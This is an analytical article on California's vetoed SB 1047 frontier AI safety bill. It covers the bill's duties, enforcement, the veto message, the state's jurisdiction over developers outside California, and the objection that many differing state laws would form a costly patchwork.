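# State or Federal Regulation of Frontier AI: The Dispute over California's SB 1047

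## SB 1047 and the question of which government should regulate

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on February 7, 2024. The state legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

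Much of the dispute over SB 1047 was about whether a state should regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These models cost a great deal to train, and people in every state use the same ones. Many opponents held that a single state should not regulate such a product. Supporters answered that Congress had failed to act and that California was home to most of the developers. People on both sides conflated the question of whether a state should write such rules with the separate question of whether the rules in SB 1047 were good.

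### What developers would have had to do

The bill's duties applied to "covered models". Under the final text, which AGORA, a public archive of AI legislation, reproduces in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power would have cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned an existing covered model, meaning it trained the model further, became a developer in its own right only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the operation thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds could change only with inflation. In June 2024 the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence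 Models Act* (2024), described the models in question as so advanced that nobody yet knew of one.

SB 1047 defined a "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same scale of loss from a model that acted with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them; or another harm of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm done with information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

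Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections, the tests for dangerous capabilities, and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, give the state Attorney General the full one on request, and review the protocol every year. Before release, the developer also had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

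SB 1047 would have held developers to a standard of "reasonable care", which comes from the ordinary law of negligence and means doing what a sensibly careful company would do in the circumstances. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. The June draft had required "reasonable assurance" that a model would pose no unreasonable risk, which sounds closer to a promise about results, so the change to reasonable care moved the test toward the developer's conduct.

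The shutdown duty was narrower than much of the debate suggested, covering only training runs and copies that the developer itself controlled. It did not cover copies of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on other people's machines. Open-source developers still had concerns. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Roll Call, in *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), that a developer who had tested properly could still be liable after somebody else modified the model and caused harm. The bill partly supported this concern, because its duty of care extended to certain modified copies as well as the original. It also partly addressed the concern by making a developer responsible only for harms that its own creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled.

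SB 1047 included three checks on developers. Developers had to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2026, and publish a redacted version of the report. Their chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance. They had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model acting without a user's request, to the Attorney General within 72 hours. The bill also protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and provided for the planning of a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

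Wiener called the requirements a light touch because, he said, they wrote into law what the largest companies had already promised to do. The committee's staff, who were plainly sympathetic to the bill, agreed that the requirements were "not onerous". The bill's text supports them in one respect, since it did not require developers to get a license or other permission from the state to train or release a model.

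### Who would have enforced it

The bill gave enforcement to the Attorney General, who could sue over a violation and ask a court for an injunction or damages. Developers faced the largest fines only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations it could reach 30 percent. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

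The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation, including experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. Newsom later described the Board as a body to oversee the development of these models, and press reports described it similarly, but the final text specified more modest powers. The state's Government Operations Agency, which was to house the Board, would have issued the rules on thresholds and audits and the guidance on preventing harm, and the Board would have had to approve them before they took effect. The bill gave the Board no power to sue a developer or block a release.

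Earlier versions of the bill gave the state a larger role. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), which collects the legislative digests, shows that the draft before the last amendments would have created a Frontier Model Division, a standing office that would receive and review developers' certifications, made under penalty of perjury, and charge fees to cover its costs. Under the June draft, the Division would also have accredited auditors and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. The legislature cut the Division and the perjury provision, and moved the first audits forward from 2028 to 2026. The amended bill therefore relied less on state oversight and more on private auditors. Opponents of a heavy new bureaucracy had reason to welcome the change, but it also gave those who doubted California's ability to judge the safety of a frontier model slightly more reason for doubt.

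### From introduction to the governor's desk

The Senate passed the bill on May 21, 2024, by 32 votes to 1, according to the roll calls in LegiScan's *Votes* (2024), and two Assembly committees then approved it by 8–0 and 9–1. Opposition grew over the summer. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) records that the Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on August 28, with seven Democrats voting no and two Republicans voting yes. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to the official record.

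Wiener's office announced different totals, 49–15 for the Assembly in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29–9 for the Senate in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Assembly members can change a recorded vote with their colleagues' consent, and several did so on other bills that day, which may explain the difference in the Assembly count. By either count, the bill passed comfortably but without enough votes to override a veto. An override takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, and the legislature did not attempt one.

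Three outside organizations sponsored Wiener's bill, meaning that they proposed or championed it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, also supported it. Its opponents included large companies such as Google and trade associations such as the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, opposed the bill partly because it considered frontier AI a federal matter on national security grounds. Eight Democratic members of the US House from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Newsom on August 15 to ask for a veto, in part because the technical standards the bill relied on were still in development. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, whose district is in San Francisco, announced her opposition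 the same month, so Newsom faced pressure from prominent members of his own party in Congress to veto a bill from its state legislators.

### How American law divides the power to regulate

Congress may legislate only under the powers listed in the US Constitution, known as its enumerated powers. The broadest in practice is the power to regulate commerce among the states, which would easily cover a safety law for AI models sold across the country.

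Unlike the federal government, states need no specific grant of power to legislate. They hold a general authority, known as the police power, to pass laws for the health, safety and welfare of their people, which is why they can license doctors and write building codes. California could therefore regulate AI without specific authorization from the federal Constitution, as long as it stayed within the limits that the Constitution places on every state. One of these limits is the dormant commerce clause, which courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce and apply to state laws even where Congress has passed nothing.

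Under the principle of federal supremacy, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this preemption, and there are several kinds.

In express preemption, the simplest kind, Congress writes into a statute that states may not legislate on some subject. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for instance, bars states from regulating the prices, routes and services of airlines.

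Field preemption applies when courts conclude that federal regulation of a subject is so complete that Congress left no room for the states, even if no statute says so. Nuclear safety is the standard example. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the federal government had occupied that field, but it still let California halt the building of new nuclear plants because the state's stated reason was economic.

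Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress or a federal agency was trying to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued under local law because her car had no airbag. Federal rules had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint, so the Supreme Court held that the suit could not go ahead.

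All of these require a federal law that displaces the state one, and in 2024 there was almost none. No federal statute set safety duties for developers of frontier models, but the drafters of SB 1047 planned for one. Section 22609 provided that the chapter would not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", though preemption would have had that effect anyway. Other provisions did more. The bill's main safety duties did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The state's audit rules and guidance had to be consistent, at a minimum, with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the Commerce Department set up in 2023 and which has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since 2025.

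### Three meanings of competence

It is easy to say that a state is not competent to regulate frontier AI, and the sentence can mean at least three things.

The claim that a state should not regulate frontier AI can rest on law, capacity or whom the rules affect. The legal claim is that the Constitution or a federal statute forbids the state to act, which courts decide using precedent and statutory text. The claim about capacity is that the state lacks the staff, money, technical knowledge or access to information that a regulator needs to do the job well. The third claim is that another level of government is better placed to decide, given whom a rule would burden and whom it would benefit. On this view, a state might have full legal power and an excellent staff and still be the wrong government to decide for people outside it.

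Wyoming shows the difference between the first two. It has the same police power as California, and its legislature could enact SB 1047 word for word. But Wyoming has fewer than 600,000 people and no frontier developer, and its attorney general would probably struggle to find anyone on staff who could judge whether a company had properly tested its model's ability to help make biological weapons. These limits would not make the law invalid, but it might accomplish very little.

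California was better placed, with the companies and several large research universities nearby, but its capacity under the final bill would still have depended heavily on the auditors, the Board's experts and guidance from AISI. These are reasons to ask how well the law would have worked, but they do not affect whether California was allowed to pass it.

Some objections to the bill fit none of the three meanings. The eight House members wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy". If that was a reason for California to wait, it applied equally to Congress, so it does not show that the federal government should be the one to regulate.

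### What the veto message said

Newsom (2024) gave the state Senate reasons for his veto other than the view that the federal government should regulate AI safety, although the veto is often remembered as a victory for that view.

He objected mainly to how the bill determined which models to regulate. Because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, he wrote, it could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous or more so. He complained that the bill made no distinction based on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology and were based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

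The first of these points has some force, because a threshold based on training cost will miss a cheap model that is good at one dangerous thing. The complaint about basic functions is weaker. The duties did apply to the whole model, however a customer used it, but they were meant to prevent mass casualties or damage on the scale of $500 million, and the bill banned release only where an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. The strength of these objections hardly matters to whether California or the federal government should regulate, because each would apply equally to an act of Congress with the same wording.

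Newsom agreed with Wiener that government could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "California will not abandon its responsibility". He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and with those who thought California had no role in regulating the technology's possible implications for national security. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", "especially" if Congress did not act, but that it had to be based on evidence and science.

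The phrase "may well be" in that sentence did not commit Newsom to signing the next bill, and he thought SB 1047 had failed the sentence's condition about evidence. The word "especially" shows that he saw Congress's silence as strengthening the case for state action, but not as a precondition for it. He did not claim that California lacked the legal power to pass the bill, or object that different states might pass different laws. He cited AISI's work on national security risks, alongside risk studies that his own agencies were carrying out, as an example of the expert groundwork he wanted, but he did not suggest that the state should hold back because of it.

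A veto message is a political document and may not give all of a governor's reasons. Roll Call reported that Newsom vetoed the bill at the urging of critics who included the members of Congress. But he did not adopt the argument for exclusive federal control, so anyone who cites the veto in support of that argument can cite the outcome but not his stated reasoning.

In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, but he was glad that the governor agreed California had a role to play. He criticized Washington for doing nothing. With the bill vetoed and Congress in what he called "continuing paralysis", the companies building the most powerful systems faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

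## Which companies a California law would reach

If Newsom had signed SB 1047, California would still have needed legal authority over each company it wanted to bind. A state can claim that authority because a developer works within its borders, or because people there use the developer's models. Either ground would apply to OpenAI, which has its headquarters in San Francisco and customers throughout the state. The choice of ground matters much more for a developer in Seattle or Hangzhou, or for a California company that is thinking of moving.

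Wiener (2024) wrote to Lofgren on August 11, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that the safety duties depended on "doing business in California" and not on a developer's location. A company that built its model elsewhere would escape them only if it did no business in what he called the fifth largest economy in the world. He gave OpenAI the same answer later that month, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Fortune (2024) described the test slightly differently, reporting that the bill applied to businesses that offer their services to Californians. A company could meet the first test but not the second by renting offices and hiring engineers in California without selling a model to anyone there.

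### What the text provided

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the official print of the final text, defines a developer as "a person that performs the initial training of a covered model", and a person as any individual, company or other nongovernmental organization. The bill does not limit where a developer is located, where it trains its models or to whom it sells them. Read literally, the definition would bind a company in Paris that trained a covered model solely for French hospitals. The legislature had already written a narrower rule in California's 2018 consumer privacy law, which expressly applies to companies that do business in the state.

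The definition of "critical infrastructure" did mention California, but it did not limit which companies the bill covered. The term meant assets whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety "in the state". The assets themselves could be elsewhere, such as a dam in Nevada that supplies power to Los Angeles. A cyberattack that blacked out Ohio would not have counted under the provision on cyberattacks unless it also crippled something California depended on, though it might have counted under the clause on other harms of comparable severity. The other critical harms had no such limit, so mass casualties from a biological weapon would have counted wherever they occurred.

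Under the act's closing sections, which AGORA reproduces, courts were to construe the act liberally in light of its purposes and, if one application was invalid, leave the others in force. A court could therefore have held the act invalid for a developer outside California and still applied it to developers in San Francisco.

### How courts would have filled the gap

Constitutional due process requires a court to have personal jurisdiction over a defendant before it can hear a case against them. A company can be sued on any claim in the states where it is "at home", usually where it has its main office and where it incorporated. Courts in other states have jurisdiction only if the company deliberately dealt with the state, for example by selling there, and the lawsuit relates to those dealings.

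In *Ford Motor v. Montana* (2021), the US Supreme Court allowed lawsuits over two car crashes in states where Ford marketed the same models, although Ford had first sold the cars involved elsewhere. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), it stopped an injured New Jersey worker from suing an English manufacturer in New Jersey. The manufacturer had sold to the United States through a distributor but had not targeted New Jersey.

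A California court with jurisdiction over a developer would then have to decide whether the statute applied to the developer's conduct. California courts presume that the legislature did not mean a law to govern events outside the state, unless the law's language, purpose, subject matter or history indicates otherwise. The Supreme Court of California's *Diamond Multimedia Systems, Inc. v. Superior Court (Pass)* (1999) traces this presumption against extraterritoriality to a 1916 case. In that case, the court annulled a workers' compensation award to a fisherman who had signed on with a California company and been hurt in Alaska.

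In *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp* (2011), three instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona sued Oracle, a software company then headquartered in California, for unpaid overtime. The Supreme Court of California held that the state's overtime law covered the full days they had worked in California. But it refused to apply the state's unfair competition law to overtime they had worked elsewhere, even though the decision not to pay was made mainly at Oracle's California headquarters. The court reasoned that adopting a mistaken policy was not unlawful in itself. The violation was the failure to pay, and nothing in the agreed facts showed that this happened in California.

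California law reached further in *Diamond Multimedia*. Investors from around the country accused a San Jose company of making false statements to prop up its share price, and the court let those who had bought their shares outside California sue under California law. The statute prohibited the manipulation wherever the victims were, and the alleged manipulation took place in California.

Which companies a California law reaches depends on which act the law regulates and where that act happens. SB 1047 would have regulated many acts, from planning before training to releasing the model, so its reach could have differed from one act to the next.

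### Four developers

A San Francisco company that trains its model in a Texas data center is at home in California, so California courts would have jurisdiction over it. The company might cite *Sullivan* and argue that the training happened in Texas. But Oracle's decision at headquarters was not itself a violation, whereas SB 1047 would have made much of a developer's headquarters work a legal duty: writing the safety protocol, putting senior staff in charge of it, assessing the model and deciding whether to release it. A company that neglected this work in San Francisco would have broken the law there. Guarding the machines is more clearly a Texas matter, though the company would presumably set the security rules at its head office.

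If a separate company owned the data center, the bill required that company to identify its large customers. California would have had a fair claim to enforce that requirement for customers in San Francisco but a poor one for customers in Houston.

A Seattle company that sells access to its model in California has deliberately entered the state's market, so a California court could hear a case about that model. *Sullivan* supports the state's position because the court repeated the general rule that a company must learn and obey the law of each state where it chooses to do business. The bill's ban on risky releases would readily apply to sales in California.

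The duties that applied before training are a harder case, because the company would have performed or neglected them in Washington, perhaps a year before any Californian used the model. California's best argument would have been that a duty to plan for safety before training is useless if it arises only at the first sale, so the legislature must have meant it to cover work done elsewhere. A court could reasonably have accepted this for models intended for California. On Wiener's account, though, the duty would also have covered a model that the company trained in Seattle and never offered to Californians, as long as the company did other business in California. Whether the Constitution would permit that depends on how far one state may regulate conduct in another.

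Now suppose that the Seattle developer has no California customers and only posts its model's weights, the trained parameters, online. SB 1047's text applied to it, because release for public use carried the same duties as a commercial launch, but California's jurisdiction over the developer is doubtful. *Nicastro* suggests that serving the whole country is different from targeting one state, and someone in Fresno who downloads the weights does so on their own initiative.

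The federal appeals court for the western states took a broader view of online business in *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025). It let a Californian sue a Canadian payments company that had allegedly put tracking software on his device, knowing that he was in California. A developer that posts a file does less than that and may not know who downloads it. The presumption against extraterritoriality also makes the state's case harder, because the developer trained, tested and posted the model in Washington. A catastrophe in California would have strengthened that case, but SB 1047 was meant to prevent catastrophes.

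Few developers that can spend $100 million on a single training run are likely to avoid doing business in California, because most will want to sell something there.

A Chinese developer whose weights Californians download is in much the same legal position. The definition of a person includes foreign companies but not government bodies, so it would exclude a laboratory that was part of the Chinese state. If the developer also sold subscriptions to Californians, a court there could probably hear a case about that service. Collecting a penalty would be harder, because a company with no staff or assets in the United States could ignore the judgment, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce it.

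The bill also gave California no way to regulate a Chinese model except through a developer. It placed no duties on websites that host weights or on people who merely download them, and a California company that fine-tuned a covered Chinese model became a developer only if it passed the bill's high thresholds for fine-tuning. Low training costs would have put some Chinese models outside the bill. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, estimated that the computing for the final training run of V3, its December 2024 model, cost less than $6 million.

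### Open weights from outside the state

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) made a similar point in an August 19 letter to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly, before the Assembly voted. Anna Eshoo was another of the eight California Democrats who had asked Newsom for a veto. The two argued that if California restricted the release of modified versions of powerful models, somebody could release them in another state and Californians could get them over the internet. They concluded that SB 1047 would have "minimal effect" on malicious actors trying to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

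They were right that California cannot keep a file out once it is online, but their conclusion is too strong, because much depends on who trained the original model. In 2024 the leading American developer of open-weight models was Meta, in Menlo Park, and Meta could not have avoided its duties under the bill by uploading a model from an office in Texas. The bill also required developers to describe in detail, before training, how their tests would assess the risks of later modification, including the removal of safeguards. California would have had no control over an altered copy posted in Nevada, but it would have had a say in whether Meta released the original.

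The objection is much stronger for models first developed outside California, and it grew stronger in 2025 as Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba released many of the most capable open-weight models. It matters little for closed models, because Californians can use them only if the developer sells or gives them access.

A federal law would have closed the regulatory gap between Nevada and California, but not the one between the United States and China. Lofgren and Eshoo argued that AI has international reach and that the federal government would have to negotiate other countries' compliance. California cannot make treaties, so the federal government has an advantage here if it does negotiate.

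### What it means to host the industry

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He gave no source, and the figure is a poor guide to SB 1047's reach, because most AI companies do not train frontier models and would not have been covered. Of the handful of companies that could plausibly have trained a covered model in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were in San Francisco, Google was in Mountain View and Meta was in Menlo Park. Microsoft and Amazon, both in the Seattle area, were the main American companies in this group outside California.

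This concentration would have made the law easier to enforce. The Attorney General could have compelled documents and testimony from a company in California without asking another state's courts for help. Many of the employees whom the bill would have protected as whistleblowers lived in the state, as did many of the people a regulator or auditor would want to hire. A developer with its offices and staff in California cannot ignore a California judgment as easily as a developer in Hangzhou can. Even while rejecting the bill, Newsom said that the state's leading position gave it a "responsibility to regulate this industry".

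The concentration of leading developers in California can also be an argument against the bill, because the state's legislature would have set terms for products used by people in 49 other states who do not elect it. In an August 21 letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) wrote that California housed "AI's biggest players" and a large community of start-ups, so a law that slowed them would endanger the country's technological lead as well as the state's.

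The presence of many AI companies in California is good evidence that the state had the practical capacity to regulate them, but much weaker evidence that it was the right government to decide for everyone else. Supporters who cited it as if it settled both questions claimed too much. A host state's concern for its own jobs and tax revenue may also distort its judgment in either direction.

### Whether developers would leave

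In her August 7 letter to Wiener, Lofgren warned that companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). OpenAI quoted the warning with approval two weeks later and added that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. The company had also paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices, according to an anonymous source in Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. The pause is weak evidence that OpenAI planned to leave, because it concerned only expansion and came during a lobbying campaign.

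Companies could not have avoided SB 1047 by incorporating outside California. OpenAI and Anthropic are already Delaware corporations, and the bill applied regardless of where a company was incorporated.

Moving a headquarters is a more serious possibility. Fortune reported that Wiener called the threat a "tired argument". Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to the House Democrats, that a company that moved its headquarters would still be subject to the law unless it gave up its California business altogether. Gandhi argued that leaving the California market made no commercial sense because compliance was cheap.

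I think the reply is mostly right, but both men relied on a "doing business" rule that the bill did not contain.

A company that moved from San Francisco to Austin would no longer be at home in California, and it would do its planning and testing in Texas. Like the Seattle company above, it would be answerable for what it sold to Californians but could contest the rest. That might help it in court, but it is hardly a reason to relocate thousands of employees.

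A law that applied only to work done in California would have rewarded companies for leaving and burdened those that stayed. Wiener gave this as one reason for the bill's design, which he said avoided putting California companies at an unfair disadvantage. But a law that applies to companies because they sell in California must also govern some work done in Washington and Texas. The more completely it prevents companies from avoiding it by moving, the more it invites the complaint that one state is regulating the others.

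Developers can withhold a model more easily than they can move. In July 2024, Meta announced that it would not release its advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in Europe. Lofgren cited this decision in her letter and attributed it to Europe's precautionary rules. The European Union has more than ten times California's population, so developers may withhold models even from a large market.

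On Wiener's reading, withholding one model from California would not have released a company from its duties under the bill as long as it did any other business there. On a narrower reading, based only on where people used the model, withholding it might have released a company in Seattle. It would not have released a company in San Francisco that wanted to use the model itself, because the bill's safeguards applied to a developer's own use for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

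Wiener also claimed that predictions of an exodus had "consistently proven false", citing the state's privacy law. Some companies do leave California, as Oracle did when it moved its headquarters to Texas in 2020, although it attributed the move to flexible working and continued to do business in California. Gandhi quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley scholar of regional economies, who said that Silicon Valley "isn't going away because of reasonable regulation that carries a small burden". That is plausible, but it assumes that the burden was small, which OpenAI disputed. OpenAI's prediction about engineers is harder to follow, because the duties fell on companies, and an engineer who moved to Austin but kept the same employer would still have worked for a company subject to them.

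A later California law provides a partial test of whether state regulation would drive developers away. On September 29, 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) describes as a "pared-back successor" to SB 1047. It requires large developers to disclose how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks, and most of it took effect on January 1, 2026. Anthropic published a framework for complying with it in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their headquarters in San Francisco and continue to sell their models to Californians. This counts against the idea that any state safety law for frontier models would make developers leave. It is weaker evidence about SB 1047, whose annual audits and ban on unreasonably risky releases would have given them more reason to go.

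## The objection to a patchwork of state laws

A developer has to follow the law in each state where it does business. Opponents of SB 1047 warned that this would produce a patchwork of differing state laws that apply to the same product or company. The objection applies even if every law is sensible, because fifty different laws could still be expensive to follow.

### What opponents said in 2024

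In its August 21 letter to Wiener, OpenAI wrote that federal policies, "rather than a patchwork of state laws", would foster innovation and help the United States lead in setting global standards. It compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which it said the federal government primarily regulates. The telephone is a poor example, because state commissions set the rates for local calls through most of the twentieth century. OpenAI named bias in hiring and deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people) as suitable subjects for state regulation.

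The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, wrote to Newsom the next day. In *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), it argued that the bill was premature and would duplicate federal efforts. The Chamber feared that a "potential new patchwork of regulations", combined with the bill's duties on developers, would discourage small businesses and start-ups from building on open-source models.

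The California Chamber of Commerce objected in April that the bill would add confusion to an "already-fragmenting" set of American AI rules. It expected inconsistencies with federal regulation, partly because the proposed Frontier Model Division would develop its own safety tests. It also complained of regulatory uncertainty "and therefore high compliance costs". The August amendments partly addressed these objections by removing the Division.

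Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, though OpenAI's letter did mention the safety protocols and the Board of Frontier Models, but only to argue that such work belonged to federal agencies. None of the three organizations named another state's law that would clash with SB 1047, since no other state had a safety law for frontier models. They were objecting to a patchwork they expected to develop.

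### Four problems with one name

The word "patchwork" covers at least four situations, which differ enormously in what they cost a developer.

Two states' laws contradict each other when a company can obey one only by breaking the other. Suppose one state required developers to publish the full results of their tests for biological weapons capability, and a second state made publishing those results a crime. A developer could not obey both laws, because people in the second state could read anything it published for the first. Other differences between state laws only add expense. If one state told developers to keep users' conversations for a year and another told them to delete conversations after 30 days, a company could obey both by sorting its users by state.

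A duty is duplicated when a developer owes it to several governments. If an intruder steals a model's weights and someone is injured as a result, the developer may have to report the incident to agencies in three states. Each report covers the same facts, so the extra work is small. Duplication becomes costly when each state requires its own version of something expensive, such as an independent audit.

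State laws can differ in their paperwork, requiring much the same information in different forms or on different dates. From 2027, for example, a large developer must renew a statement about its ownership every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. Such differences take up lawyers' time but do not affect the model.

A patchwork of state laws creates uncertainty about future requirements. A developer that starts training a model in January cannot know what each state will require by the time the model is ready. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that prohibited the release of any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it in December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and by the end of March 2026 they had removed the prohibition. Until then, a company planning a release for 2027 would have had to guess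 whether the prohibition would apply. Congress can also change its laws, but a developer regulated only by Congress would have just one legislature to monitor.

### What a patchwork would cost

A simple model shows how much depends on which of these problems a developer faces. Suppose that several states regulate frontier models, and that dealing with each state's agency costs the developer a fixed sum for filing. If the rules are cumulative, so that one safety protocol written for the strictest state also satisfies the others, then:

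total cost = cost of meeting the strictest state's rules + (number of states × filing cost)

If the rules conflict, the developer needs a separate compliance program, or a separate version of its product, for each state:

total cost = sum of the costs of meeting every state's rules + (number of states × filing cost)

Suppose each state's rules cost $10 million a year to meet and each state's filings cost $200,000. The table adds an intermediate case, in which one protocol satisfies every state but each state requires its own $1 million audit. The $10 million includes the first audit.

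| Situation | 3 states | 20 states |
|---|---|---|
| One protocol satisfies every state | $10.6 million | $14 million |
| One protocol, but a separate audit for each state | $12.6 million | $33 million |
| Conflicting rules | $30.6 million | $204 million |

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, 20 cumulative laws would cost about 3 percent of revenue, and 20 conflicting laws would cost about 41 percent. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever filing is cheap relative to compliance.

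In practice, one state may be strictest about audits and another about reporting deadlines, so a single protocol has to combine the strictest requirements of each. If each of the 20 states added one duty of its own that cost $500,000, the total in the first row would rise from $14 million to $24 million, still far below $204 million.

The strictest rule might also be very expensive for developers. If a state banned a model outright, its developer could lose most of the product's value. But one state could cause that loss even if no other state had passed a law, so this is an objection to the severity of a single law rather than to a patchwork.

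Uncertainty about new state laws can cost a company more than its filings. A 5 percent chance that a new law will force it to repeat a $100 million training run has an expected cost of $5 million, compared with $4 million for filing in 20 states.

Compliance costs would be ruinous, as opponents claim, only if states passed laws that contradict one another, or at least refused to accept each other's audits.

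### More than 1,000 bills

People who think a patchwork is already forming often cite the number of AI bills in state legislatures. In an August post, OpenAI (2025) warned of a patchwork made up of "some subset of the 1,000" bills then before the states.

The National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 1,033 AI-related bills in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 SUPPLEMENTAL* (2025). MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 bills introduced and 144 enacted, up from 634 and 99 in 2024. *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump’s Opposition to State-Level Laws* reports that one tally for 2026 passed 1,500.

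But the total is much smaller under narrower definitions. The same National Conference counted 589 bills aimed at the private sector in 2025, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counted only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI and found 210, of which about 20 had passed or become law. In the Forum's breakdown by subject, frontier and foundation models accounted for 2.9 percent of bills and AI safety, a separate category, for 5.4 percent. Government use of AI accounted for 14.6 percent, employment 9.6 percent, health 8.8 percent and chatbots 3.8 percent.

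Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, reviewed the more than 1,000 state bills said to concern AI. In *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*, Adler (2025) estimated that roughly 40 percent were not really about AI and that roughly 90 percent of the rest put no specific requirement on AI developers. That would leave about 60 of every 1,000 bills, and only about a dozen would become law, since about 80 percent of state bills never do. Adler thought that perhaps 40 proposals a year mattered for frontier development, and asked critics to point to actual contradictions between them instead of citing the total. These are rough estimates by someone arguing a case, but Dean Ball, who is on the other side of the debate and worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, also thought that only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation, according to the Consumer Federation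 of America (2025).

The other bills still matter to OpenAI, which trains frontier models but also sells a chatbot. Companion chatbots, designed to act as friends or partners, were the most active area of state AI lawmaking in 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts more than 100 bills and 14 states that enacted a law on them or something similar that year. Those laws could well impose conflicting requirements on a company with users in every state.

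But they are a weak argument against a law like SB 1047. A state that declined to regulate catastrophic risk would still have its hiring and deepfake bills, and OpenAI told Wiener in 2024 that states were welcome to legislate on those subjects.

### The three frontier safety laws

By December 2026, three states had enacted safety laws specifically for frontier developers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and again in amended form on March 27, 2026. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026.

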